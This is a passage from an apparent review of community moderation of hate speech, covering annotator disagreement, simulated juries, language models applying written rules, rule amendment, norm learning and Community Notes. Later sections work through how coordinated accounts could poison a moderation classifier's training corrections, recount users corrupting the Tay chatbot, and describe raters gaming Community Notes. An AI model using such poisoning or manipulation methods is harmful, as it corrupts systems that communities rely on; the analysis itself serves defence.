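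The disagreement Chance and colleagues found is a serious problem for this position. If members of the targeted group disagree, "the group's view" is the result of a vote, which can override a minority within the group. Somebody also has to decide who belongs to the group. The trans interviewee who regarded the f-slur as other people's word might count as an insider under a rule for LGBTQIA+ people and as an outsider under a rule for gay men.

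Extra weight can still be justified, because it doesn't require the group to agree. If the two gay members in the example had split, doubling their votes would have given five votes for removal and two against, and the other members would have decided the outcome. Extra weight changes the result only when enough of the people affected lean the same way. Letting any one member of the group veto a decision would be much harder to defend.

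Muhumuza and colleagues recommend recruiting annotators from targeted communities, but warn that repeated exposure to slurs and threats can harm these annotators. A forum would also need to know who is gay, Muslim or disabled, which some members have good reason to keep private.

Fleisig and colleagues found a partial solution to the privacy problem. They predicted how offensive individual people would find a comment on a scale from 0 to 4. A model given only the text was off by 0.88 points on average. Adding either the person's demographic details or their answers to a survey about their online experiences, such as whether they had been a target of toxic content, reduced the error to 0.79. Adding both reduced it to 0.69. The survey could therefore replace the demographic questions for predicting ratings, but a forum would still need to know who belongs to a group to give that group's votes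 more weight. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) explores grouping annotators by how often they agree with one another, which would not require anyone to declare an identity.

### Predicted votes and chosen juries

Five members can't vote on thousands of posts a day, so several systems predict how particular people would vote. The best-known early example is jury learning, which Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) tested on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people.

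The model predicts how every annotator in the dataset would rate a new comment, using the text, the annotator's earlier ratings and the groups the annotator belongs to. The person running the system specifies a jury, such as six women and six men. The software draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings in each, and takes the median of the 100 averages as the verdict. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

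On a scale from 0 to 4, an ordinary classifier's prediction of an individual's rating was off by 0.90 on average. A model given only the groups the person belonged to was off by 0.81, and one also given who the person was was off by 0.61. Group membership accounted for less than a third of the improvement, which fits the finding that people in the same group often disagree. The ordinary classifier had done worst at predicting Black annotators' ratings, and the error fell most for them, from 1.12 to 0.65.

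Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators from Discord, Reddit and Twitch to choose juries for an imaginary platform. In the 16 juries they could analyse, the share of non-white jurors was 2.9 times that in the original pool of annotators, which was 74% white. On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's verdicts, mostly on comments that had divided the annotators more than usual. This shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new verdicts were better, and there may be no neutral way to test that.

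Moderators could pick whichever jury gives the answer they want. In the five-vote example, swapping one juror is enough to change the outcome. Gordon and colleagues accept that someone could choose racist jurors and get a racist classifier, and that a platform could blame the jury for its own decisions. They reply that every classifier already has a jury, made up of whoever happened to label the data. They want platforms to publish the jury's composition so that people can challenge it.

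The objection that the jurors never see the post is harder to answer. A seat for a Black woman is filled by a prediction of what a particular Black woman would say, and such predictions are least accurate for the people whom a jury is often meant to include. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran 15 prediction algorithms on 46 datasets and found that the more a person disagreed with other annotators, the worse the algorithms predicted that person's ratings. For yes-or-no labels, each standard deviation of disagreement was equivalent to about 2.5 extra mistakes per 100 predictions. The algorithms were not significantly better at predicting people who had supplied more ratings.

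Part of this may be unavoidable, since some people who often disagree answer carelessly, and no algorithm can predict careless answers. Still, a forum should check a simulated jury against the real votes of its dissenting members before trusting it to represent them.

Predictions of individual votes could also let each member see a different version of the forum. The greeting would be hidden from the three people who object to it and stay visible to the other two. This respects more people's preferences than any single verdict, but it doesn't settle whether the author broke a rule or should receive a warning. Chance and colleagues also report concerns that personal filters shift the work of moderation onto users and weaken shared norms. In one earlier study they cite, a participant objected to an on-off setting for the n-word because it would also hide reclaimed uses by Black users.

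### Keeping the disagreement and still deciding

Other researchers prefer not to reduce the votes to one label. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes perspectivism, a movement that treats disagreement between annotators as information instead of error. A regular competition, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), has two tasks: predicting what share of people will choose each label, and predicting which label each person will choose. For the greeting, a perfect answer to the first task would be 60% "violation" and 40% "acceptable".

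Some disagreement is not worth preserving. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise, caused by inattention or unclear instructions, from disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experiences. If one of the five members clicked the wrong button, the 60% figure includes a mistake. A forum can reduce this noise by asking members to vote again later, or to give a reason, before it treats a split as a real difference of opinion.

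A forum also has to decide what to do with the post. Sending it to a moderator only passes the decision to someone else, and doing nothing leaves the post up, which is what two of the five wanted. A perspectivist can reply that the split should affect what the forum does, even though the split alone doesn't determine the decision. A forum might put a warning over a post if 60% of members consider it a violation, but suspend the author only if 95% do. It could also tell the author that members were divided, which a majority label would hide.

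Language models may help to find the divisive posts, but the forum must still choose how to handle them. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human annotators. In the studies where people agreed relatively well, the models' average agreement with a person whose labels had been held back was about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones. The models also tended to disagree with one another on the texts that divided people. A forum could therefore ask several models and treat disagreement among them as a sign that members may disagree too. But *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) cautions that models trained to reason through rewards for checkable answers may overlook important disagreements between people, so agreement among such models would be weak evidence that members agree.

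Members can also talk to one another before they vote, which should work best when they disagree because they are missing information. Someone who learns that the author and the friend are both gay may change their vote, as in the last row of the table. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), annotators who discussed hate-speech labels came to understand one another's views better, which is useful even when nobody changes a label. Some members will find that they disagree about the wording of the rule, which may then need revising.

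Discussion has its own risks. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) notes that the success of a discussion can depend on whether participants know how to argue well and include one another. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, raise the concern that early remarks can sway a group, so that the same people might judge two similar cases differently. If the first person to speak about the greeting calls it disgusting, the two gay members may decide not to argue. Collecting private votes before and after the discussion would at least show whether and how people had changed their judgements.

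Whatever method a forum chooses, the losing side may not accept the result. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed American Facebook users moderation decisions and varied who had supposedly made them. The users considered expert panels more legitimate than algorithms or juries of users, but their judgements of legitimacy depended more on whether they agreed with the decision than on who had made it. So on a large platform, a fairer voting rule probably won't do much to make a decision acceptable to people who think it is wrong. Members of a small forum who know their moderators might respond differently.

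A forum that stores individual votes can more easily change its method later. If it kept all five votes, it could switch from a majority to a weighted vote next year and recalculate every old label. If it stored only the word "violation", it would have to ask everyone again. However, the stored votes would show how each person judged sensitive posts, and a weighted vote would also require their group membership, so the forum would have to protect this data carefully.

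## Revising the written rule

Suppose the forum has voted to let a gay member greet a friend with the f-slur, but its moderation system still removes such posts. The forum could either retrain the model on the corrected posts, as in the Wikipedia experiments, or rewrite the rule and have a model read it whenever it judges a post.

### Weights or words

Retraining a model changes millions of its weights in ways nobody can read. Members can only find out what changed by running posts through the new model, and verdicts may have changed even on posts that nobody corrected. To undo the retraining, a developer has to restore a saved copy of the old weights, which also discards anything else the model has learned since. A member who objects can dispute a label or a verdict, but can't dispute the wording of the new norm because it isn't written down.

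An edit to a written rule may be a single sentence that everyone can read. The forum can debate it before it takes effect, and keep the old version so that it can restore that sentence without changing the others. These advantages depend on members seeing the text given to the model. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, warn that moderators may keep the instructions private so that people can't get around them, and may reword rules to suit the machine. The rule members debate could then differ from the one the model applies. Publishing the instructions doesn't reveal how the model interprets them, because that also depends on its weights.

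A correction can also go into a library of past cases. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares each new post with 40,000 earlier ones and retrieves the 16 most similar. Each retrieved case that is similar enough counts as a vote for its own label, and if none is, a person decides. When the policy changes, staff relabel the affected cases without changing the model. Members could inspect and reverse any of these labels. But a newcomer given 40,000 decisions and no rule would, like Hart's boy at the church door, have to guess which details matter.

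### How a model classifies from a rule

An early system of this kind was CPL-NoViD, by He, May and Lerman (2024). It fills in a template with the subreddit's name, the text of one rule, up to six comments from the conversation and the question of whether the last comment violates the rule. The language model T5 then estimates the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word, and the more probable word is the verdict. Training on the removals in NormVio, the Reddit dataset built by Park and colleagues, makes the right word more probable.

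Because the rule is part of the question, the model can also judge rules that it never saw in training. When He and colleagues left all the hate-speech rules out of the training data, the model scored an F1 of 77.8% on them, compared with 78.6% when it had trained on them. Across all nine types of rule it averaged 78.2%, slightly ahead of the 76.5% for Park and colleagues' design. The advantage was larger with little data: with ten training examples per rule type, CPL-NoViD scored 53.9% and a comparison model 42.0%. (The paper's results for 100 examples are identical to those for the full dataset, which looks like a copying error.)

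These scores don't show that the model was following the rule, because a model could do well on NormVio by recognising the sort of comment that moderators usually remove. A better test is to change the rule and keep the comment the same.

Larger language models made it possible to skip training on moderation decisions. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of downloadable models that read whatever policy a developer supplies, reason about it in writing and then label the content. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test that used several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under every policy. The larger model scored 46.3%, compared with 43.2% for OpenAI's general model gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples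 can still do better. It also warns that the model's written reasoning may not reflect the policy it received, so a member who disputes that reasoning may be disputing something that isn't in the forum's policy.

In 2025, Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective API, ran a public competition to predict the probability that a Reddit comment broke a given rule. According to TheJoAI's *Jigsaw*, entrants' software had to finish within 12 hours and run without internet access, so it could not send the comments to a commercial model online. According to CLIST's *Jigsaw* (2025), with 39 days left, the entrant in 71st place had a score of 0.92 on the competition's metric, and the one in 1,377th place had 0.54.

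Other systems read all of a community's rules together. In *Asking for It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2026) trained small models to pick the rule that best applies to a comment, and found that the models also worked on rules and communities absent from the training data. Reddit has tested a tool called Rules Hub in over 700 communities. Its language models judge whether a post matches the "intent" of a subreddit's rule, and moderators choose whether the tool flags suspected violations or removes them, according to Android Authority (2026).

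### Tests on communities' own rules

*PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,885 rules from 1,989 subreddits. For each comment, a model had to name the rule the comment broke or answer that it broke none. Half of the comments broke a rule, so always answering "none" would score 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 55.0% with only the comment and 57.7% with the most helpful context, according to figures reproduced in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026).

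GPT-5.2 named the right rule for 40.9% of the violations, whereas a system that always answers "none" would catch none of them. But it also wrongly flagged 30.8% of the innocent comments. Suppose a forum receives 1,000 comments, of which 50 are violations. At those rates, the model would name the right rule for about 20 violations and wrongly flag about 293 innocent comments. The real number of false alarms might be lower, because the innocent comments in the test came from the same discussions as the violations and may be harder to judge than most. Kachwala and colleagues found that models detected violations of widespread rules, such as civility, more easily than violations of rules peculiar to one community.

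A newer model, GPT-5.5, had similar trouble with policies supplied at run time. It averaged 54.2% on the rule-matching score in *SafePyramid* (2026), and nearly all the models did worse as the policies became less familiar. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 23.6% when applying a whole policy and 52.4% when judging one rule at a time, while GPT-5.5 gained only 1.3 points from the same change. A forum that uses a small model should therefore probably ask it about each rule separately, although this takes more computing time.

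Models do worst where moderators disagree. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, studied five years of moderation records from 24 subreddits and found that about one case in seven was disputed. They gave six models, including GPT-5 Mini, each subreddit's name, description and rules. The best model scored an F1 of about 0.61 on cases that human moderators had decided without dispute, and about 0.51, close to what guessing would give, on cases where they had overruled one another. Some of these disputes may have come from carelessness, but others probably concerned posts that the written rule didn't settle.

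### Whether an amendment changes the verdicts

*LPG* (2026) describes the kind of test that CPL-NoViD lacked. The researchers took content that broke a policy and deleted only the rule it broke, so the right verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, gave that verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which is specialised for moderation, did so in only 36%. A model could therefore keep enforcing a rule after a forum has repealed it.

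Adding an exception can fail too. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) added a sentence to the hate-speech policy given to ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. They tested the change on the 300 posts containing slurs that Chance and colleagues had collected earlier. The model's F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Its average estimate of the probability that a post was a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones.

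Chance and Chang conclude that the model became more lenient without getting better at telling the two uses apart. The averages allow a slightly kinder reading, since the estimate fell twice as far for reclaimed uses. But the F1 score doesn't demonstrate much. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a system that called every post reclaimed would score

F1 = 2 × 0.59 × 1 ÷ (0.59 + 1) ≈ 0.74

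which is higher than ShieldGemma managed with the new sentence. Definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use also improved GPT-4o's F1 but lowered Llama 3's. The models' explanations borrowed words from the definition of reclaimed use even when the verdict was "derogatory", so an explanation that repeats the new rule is poor evidence that the model applied it. These are older models, and current ones may handle exceptions better.

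Lu and colleagues note that a minor change in phrasing can alter a model's decision about the same post. A forum should therefore rerun old cases after every edit, even one meant only to tidy the language.

Past decisions can help a model interpret a rule. Mazzoni and Failla tested Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability instead of written text, on Facebook's 41 hate-speech policies. It chose exactly the right outcome for 29.4% of sentences when it had only the policies, and for 51.6% when it also saw five similar sentences with their past decisions. A second model, Laya, improved from 6.2% to 15.5%, but adding past cases made it slightly worse on the six largest communities in PluRule. A model that relies on past decisions can also repeat their mistakes and biases.

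### Amending a rule through cases

Cases can help members write rules as well. In *PolicyCraft*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a website where members propose a rule and test it against concrete cases. Anyone can add a case and record whether the current wording would allow it, forbid it or leave it unclear. Separately, members vote on whether the community ought to allow it. If the majority vote conflicts with the wording, the site suggests editing the rule. If most members are unsure about the case, it makes no suggestion, because new wording can't settle a question that members haven't answered. Anyone who edits the rule must then check the other cases attached to it, since a change that corrects the result for one case may make it wrong for another.

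A forum could use this procedure on a rule that consists of three words, "No hate speech." A gay member greets a gay friend with the f-slur. The rule leaves the case unclear, and most members vote to allow it, so they amend the rule:

> Do not use slurs, except about yourself or a group you belong to.

This permits the greeting. Then someone writes, in polite language, that gay people should not exist. The amended rule allows it, because the message contains no slur. Around the same time, a straight member asks for advice and quotes the slur that a stranger shouted at his brother, which the amended rule forbids. Members vote the other way on both posts and amend the rule again:

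> Do not attack or demean people for their race, religion, sex, sexuality or disability, with or without a slur. You may use a slur about your own group in a friendly way, or quote one to report what somebody said.

The table shows how each version treats these posts and a plain insult.

| Case | Members' vote | "No hate speech" | First amendment | Second amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A straight member insults a gay member with the f-slur | Forbid | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
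| A gay member greets a gay friend with it | Allow | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed |
| Someone writes politely that gay people should not exist | Forbid | Unclear | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A straight member quotes the slur to ask for advice | Allow | Unclear | Forbidden | Allowed |

The second amendment is consistent with all four votes, but it still leaves some cases unclear. A gay member might use the word in a friendly way to another gay member who hates the word, and the rule doesn't specify whose view of "friendly" counts. Moderators may also be unable to check who belongs to which group.

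The same table can help diagnose the software. The wording of the second amendment already agrees with the members, so if the model still removes the greeting under it, the fault is probably in how the model applies the wording. The forum might then add the greeting as an example, ask the model about each clause separately, or try another model.

Kuo and colleagues tested their site with 68 students in two university classes, who wrote rules about using generative AI in their coursework. In each class, one randomly chosen group used the full site for three days. The other group used a version without the features for cases but could still bring up cases in discussion. The students then voted on the rules their own group had written.

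| | Class 1, with cases | Class 1, without | Class 2, with cases | Class 2, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 20 | 22 | 12 | 14 |
| Rules proposed | 19 | 31 | 11 | 19 |
| Rules with majority support | 14 (74%) | 7 (23%) | 8 (73%) | 7 (37%) |

In the second class, the two groups produced almost the same number of popular rules. The percentages differ mainly because the group without cases also proposed more unpopular ones. In the first class, the group with cases produced twice as many popular rules. Students with the full site also found it easier to understand why others disagreed with them. Cases raised by someone else prompted 32% of their edits and new rules, compared with 19% in the other groups.

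The cases may not be the only reason for the result. Unlike the other version, the full site also had AI assistants that suggested cases and wording. Two of the researchers taught the classes, and students had to take part to get their grade. Students from outside the classes rated the two sets of rules about equally. Some preferred the clearer guidance in the rules written with cases, while others thought there was too much of it to remember. A hate-speech rule with an exception for every past dispute could also be too much to remember. Disagreements about slurs may also be harder to resolve than disagreements about homework.

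An earlier project by Kuo and others let Wikipedia editors assemble examples for evaluating AI systems and influence how the examples were collected. *Wikibench* (2024) reports that the data from a field study captured where editors agreed, disagreed or were unsure. A forum could keep a similar set of cases and run its model on them after each amendment to its rule. It would need to treat contested cases separately, because a model shouldn't be penalized for departing from a verdict that half the members reject.

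### Revision as a search problem

Researchers who study software agents have asked whether a computer could find the amendment by itself. In *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision*, Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021) consider norms that come into force when a condition occurs and lapse at a deadline. The computer is given a set of traces, which are ordered records of what agents did, each labelled by whether the system met its objective, such as avoiding collisions. The task is to find a norm that forbids the traces in which the system failed and permits those in which it succeeded.

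For example, suppose a forum's rule is "never use this word for another member", and its records contain three traces.

| Trace | Label |
|---|---|
| Sam asks Alex to stop using the word for him; Alex uses it | Bad |
| Alex uses the word for Sam, who has made no request | Good |
| Sam asks Alex to stop, later withdraws the request, and Alex uses the word | Good |

The existing rule forbids all three traces. A revised norm could take effect when a member asks you to stop (its condition), forbid using the word for that member, and end when the member withdraws the request (its deadline). This norm would forbid only the first trace. But a ban that applied only immediately after a request would also fit these traces, so the forum would need a record of someone using the word a week after a request to choose between the two norms.

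*Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) calls a revision a relaxation if the new norms permit everything the old ones permitted and more, and a strengthening if they permit only part of what the old ones permitted. The change to the rule about Sam is a relaxation. The forum's second amendment to its hate-speech rule is neither, because it permits quotations that the first amendment forbade and forbids polite attacks that the first permitted.

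Revising a norm is difficult because there are so many possible versions. Suppose 20 yes-or-no features describe each event, and each part of a norm can require, exclude or ignore each feature. The condition alone then has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, versions. Combining the condition, the forbidden behaviour and the deadline gives 3⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10²⁸, possible norms. A computer can quickly check one candidate against the traces, but Dell'Anna and colleagues proved that finding one that fits is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Practical programs can use shortcuts or restrict the form of the norm. People would still have to choose the features and agree on the labels, which may be the hardest parts for hate speech.

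### What a community may not decide

A forum can amend only the rules it controls. If queer Turkish speakers on Instagram agreed among themselves to allow the word in the Berlin video, Meta could still remove it under its platform-wide rule. On Reddit, company staff can override volunteer moderators and, in extreme cases, replace them or close the subreddit, as Alipour and colleagues describe. Reddit also sometimes changes its own rules, and a staff member announced updates to Rule 1 in ailewu's *Sharing our latest Transparency Report and Rule 1 Updates*.

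The law sets another limit, which varies between countries. Germany's criminal code punishes incitement to hatred against national, racial, religious or ethnic groups, whereas the First Amendment protects most hate speech in the United States from punishment by the government. A forum's members can usually choose to be stricter than the law, but their vote can't make an illegal post legal. A model told to enforce "the law on hate speech" might also apply the wrong country's standards, such as German standards to an American forum.

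A community that uses a company's model may also be restricted by the model itself. Neumann and colleagues explain that developers design these models to follow the company's instructions over a customer's when the two conflict. A community could vote to permit reclaimed slurs, and the model might still follow its developer's instruction to treat them as hateful. Keeping the platform's rules, the legal requirements and the community's own rule in separate texts would at least show members which they can amend.

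## Newcomers, hostile feedback and missing shared vocabulary

If anyone can join a forum, it will soon include people who had no part in writing its rules. Some of them won't know the community's norms, some will want to undermine them, and some will use words the regulars don't understand.

### A newcomer who assumes the norms are shared

A newcomer could start by assuming that most people in the community follow the same norms, whatever those are. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built this assumption into agents that learn norms by Bayes' rule, and tested how well the agents learned.

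The agents live in a simulated orchard, where they earn a point for each apple they eat. Apples grow back more slowly as the nearby river fills with dirt. Some agents look like cleaners, some like farmers and some like "egalitarians". The experienced agents follow up to five norms, such as a ban on taking apples from someone else's land and a duty for cleaners to clean the river once it is more than 30% dirty. The newcomer starts by giving each of 68 candidate norms a probability of 5%.

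Because the newcomer knows that everyone likes apples, it can notice when somebody passes one up. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent standing next to an apple on a neighbour's land would leave it 80% of the time if there were a ban and 10% of the time if there were none. Each time the newcomer sees someone leave such an apple, it multiplies the odds of a ban by 8. Three such observations raise the probability of a ban from 5% (odds of 1:19) to about 96% (about 27:1). The newcomer adopts a norm once its probability reaches 95%.

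Assuming that norms are shared makes this fast, because the newcomer can pool its observations of all the agents and doesn't have to work out what each one believes about the norms. It learned most of the five norms within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods that learned habits by trial and error needed millions.

It also learned many norms that didn't exist. In the table, precision is the percentage of adopted norms that were real, and recall is the percentage of real norms that the newcomer adopted. The figures are averages over 13 runs.

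| Real norms | Precision, 75 steps | Recall, 75 steps | Precision, 300 steps | Recall, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 9 | 6 | 57 |
| 2 | 19 | 27 | 12 | 82 |
| 3 | 24 | 37 | 18 | 83 |
| 4 | 35 | 36 | 22 | 83 |
| 5 | 47 | 25 | 32 | 83 |

Watching for longer helped the newcomer find the real norms, but it picked up false ones even faster. When there was one real norm, about 16 of every 17 norms it adopted were false. Some of these were near-duplicates, such as a duty to clean at 40% dirt as well as at 30%, and probably did little harm. Others were mistakes about why something never happened. For example, the newcomer sometimes concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty. It never saw anyone move then because the cleaners never let the river get that dirty.

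The newcomer made the opposite mistake about farmers' duty to pay cleaners. To pay, a farmer had to chase a cleaner across the orchard, and often failed. The newcomer took these failures as evidence that no such duty existed, and after 300 steps its average confidence in the norm was only 0.4.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan then simulated six agents with limited lifespans, replacing each one that died with a newcomer. Three of the agents knew the norms at the start. A ban on picking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but duties did not survive reliably even when they lived for 600. A newcomer could learn a ban by watching all five of the other agents, but the duties of its own role from only one. The agents also chose again every ten steps which uncertain norms to follow, so they often left jobs unfinished, which gave newcomers less to observe.

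The norms did benefit the group. When the experienced agents followed all five, the group's total reward kept rising and few fields dried out. Most of the benefit seems to have come from cleaning the river, the kind of duty that the changing population forgot.

### When the norms are not shared

In their last experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan started with three learners and no established norms, so the assumption was false at first, but the learners made it true. When one tried out a possible norm, the others took its behaviour as evidence that the norm existed and started to comply too. Many of the resulting norms were useless. For example, a ban on moving while facing east emerged in about six of the 13 runs, if the paper's "0.46%" is a proportion with a stray percentage sign.

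A divided community is harder for this kind of learner. Suppose half the agents respect a ban on taking a neighbour's apples and half have never accepted it, and the newcomer sees ten apples left alone and ten taken. With the figures above, each apple taken multiplies the odds of a ban by 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or 0.22. The twenty observations together raise the odds to about 17 to 1 in favour, so the newcomer nearly adopts the ban as a norm for everyone. If it expected people to break a real ban only 5% of the time instead of 20%, the same observations would convince it that there was no ban. Either conclusion would be wrong for half the agents.

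The newcomer could get this right if its candidates included a ban that applied to only one camp, and if it could see who belonged to which. In the orchard, duties depend on role, and each role has a distinct appearance. A forum may similarly allow only gay members to use a reclaimed slur, but a newcomer often can't see who is gay. A forum newcomer also doesn't know what everybody wants, and that knowledge helped make the orchard easy.

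Human newcomers face a similar problem when old members assume that everyone already knows the norms. Hachyderm's *A Minute from the Moderators* describes how large numbers of Twitter users moved in 2022 to the Fediverse, a network of independently run social media servers. The older members had unwritten norms about content warnings and image descriptions, and many of them yelled at newcomers who didn't follow these. The moderators write that the newcomers "were punished for not already knowing." They say many newcomers learned to expect abuse and ignore it, and so missed the message. This is testimony from one server's moderators, with no measurements, but it suggests that a sanction loses its value as a signal if it comes too often and without a reason.

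### Six corrections in a block of 512

The Wikipedia ensemble's rule for copying corrections gives a small group a lot of influence. Suppose six accounts working together each correct one edit in a block of 512 edits with about 38 violations. The mini-batch algorithm of Freitas dos Santos and colleagues divides the number of violations by the number of corrections, so it makes about six copies of each correction (38 ÷ 6).

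Each classifier then trains on 38 violations, 38 ordinary regular edits and about 36 copies of the corrected edits. The six corrections make up 1.2% of the block but about a third of each classifier's training data. Without copying, that share would be 7%. Each corrected edit appears about 72 times across an ensemble of 12 classifiers, so majority voting offers no protection.

The next table shows how the hostile accounts' influence depends on what other members do.

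| Hostile corrections | Honest corrections | Copies of each | Hostile share of all copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 38 | 100% |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 100% |
| 6 | 2 | 5 | 75% |
| 6 | 30 | 1 | 17% |

If nobody else corrects anything, one hostile account has as much influence as six. The formula doesn't include the size of the community, so hostile accounts only need to outnumber the people who send corrections in the same block, which on most forums would be a handful.

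Hostile corrections probably do more lasting damage when they make the system stricter. Members can see and report insults that a group has persuaded the system to accept, but if the group persuades it to treat friendly greetings as violations, only the people who posted them will know they were removed.

The trolls who mass-reported the queer Arabic account were attempting the second kind of attack on human moderators. Hachyderm's moderators describe a subtler version, in which people report queer and Black members for conduct that they overlook in others. Suppose gay members and other members each write 100 mildly rude posts, and people report 30 of the gay members' posts and five of the others'. Even if every report is accurate, a classifier trained on them would still learn to treat the way gay members write as a sign of a violation.

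The best-known case of users corrupting a system that learned from them is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Users got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day, blaming a coordinated attack. Some of the worst messages came from a feature that made Tay repeat whatever a user told it to, so it is unclear how much of the behaviour Tay had learned.

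A forum using the Wikipedia method could limit the damage by capping the number of copies or by waiting until several members had made the same correction. Neither would stop a group with enough accounts. To stop such a group, the forum would need to look at which members agree with each other.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

X, formerly Twitter, does this in Community Notes, a programme in which volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, set out the formula that the algorithm uses to explain each rating, which is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful:

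predicted rating = overall tendency + rater's friendliness + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm finds the values that best fit all the ratings. A note is published only if its helpfulness is at least about 0.4, its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks.

Suppose raters fall into two camps with viewpoints of 0.8 and −0.8, and the first two terms add up to 0.3 for everyone. If both camps rate a note 1, its helpfulness is 0.7 and its viewpoint is 0, so it passes. If the first camp rates a note 1 and the second rates it 0, its helpfulness is 0.2 and its viewpoint is 0.625, so it fails both tests. In this simplified calculation, the result would be the same if the first camp sent ten times as many raters. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) makes the same point about fake upvotes, which add volume but not diversity. But it also demonstrates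 that a coordinated group can sometimes fake agreement between opposing sides, at least when only the core formula is used. The versions that X and Meta use also have components aimed at abuse, targeted manipulation and groups that rate notes together.

The algorithm also shrinks the score of a note with few ratings. According to Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, the effect is roughly that of adding nine ratings of zero helpfulness to every note:

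helpfulness score = average helpfulness × number of ratings ÷ (number of ratings + 9)

A note with an average of 0.7 therefore needs 12 ratings to reach 0.4. This guards against a few friends approving each other's notes, but it also means that a mildly favourable rating can disqualify a note. If a thirteenth person rates the note "somewhat helpful", which is 0.2 above the baseline of 0.3, the score falls to 0.39 and the note no longer qualifies.

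Laprevotte proposes comparing a note with earlier ones instead. Under this rule, X would publish a note if, compared with each of a set number of already published notes, its support was at least as strong and its opposition no stronger. The rule caps the weight of any one rating, and a note must still qualify after an imaginary rating of maximum opposition is added. In a replay of 857,256 real notes, the rule published about three-quarters of those that X had published, typically about an hour sooner, plus 35,945 others. A forum could use a similar test for its corrections, acting on one only if another objection would not change the decision.

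Requiring agreement across camps makes it hard to get a bad note published, but it also makes good notes easy to block. Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated data with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters. When ratings were as sparse as on X, the algorithm failed to publish more than 40% of the helpful notes in every condition they tried, even though all the raters were honest. They then added raters who, without coordinating, marked down any note they thought was helpful. X's software has a filter that removes people whose ratings keep disagreeing with the outcome, and it worked while these raters were few. Once they reached about 12% of the total and behaved this way consistently, they shifted the outcome itself, so the filter stopped catching them and the algorithm published no helpful notes. The simulation may overstate the danger to X, which has other defences, but the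 failure would matter to any forum that copied only the basic formula.

A forum that applied this test to corrections would ignore the six hostile accounts if they always voted together. It might also ignore the gay members. If only they and their friends want to restore a greeting that contains a reclaimed slur, the formula could attribute their support to viewpoint and leave the greeting blocked. The test favours whatever the system already does, so the starting point matters a great deal. A small forum may also never collect a dozen ratings on one post.

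### Evidence that a filter removes

A system that blocks posts before anyone sees them prevents the reactions that would reveal its mistakes. If a filter wrongly learns that the affectionate greeting is a violation, members can't answer it, upvote it or choose to leave it up. Unless the author objects, the blocked post stays in the training data as another violation, and the next round of training strengthens the error.

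A forum could check for this by showing a random sample of blocked posts to a few members. At the error rates calculated earlier for the mini-batch ensemble, the system would block 162 of every 1,000 edits, 95 of them harmless. A random sample of 20 blocked edits would contain about 12 harmless ones, so even a small check would reveal a problem this large. Only the reviewers would have to read the abuse in the sample.

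Something similar happens in Community Notes. X displays a note to everyone only after it has gathered enough ratings, so a note that is short of ratings has fewer chances to get them. Laprevotte found 178,783 notes that were rated well enough to be published but had too few ratings. Among those old enough to follow up, 44% received no more ratings from eligible raters after their first day, and 69% received none after their third. People also lose interest in the posts, so being hidden is probably not the only reason. The figures don't include published notes, which would be a useful comparison.

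People, as well as posts, can disappear from the data. Truong and colleagues report that 63% of people who wrote their first note in early 2023 were still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who started in late 2024. People whose notes X never publishes are less likely to continue, but rejection may not be the cause, because people who write poor notes may also be less committed. These findings also don't show whether a hate-speech filter causes people who feel unwelcome to leave a forum, though the mechanism would be much the same.

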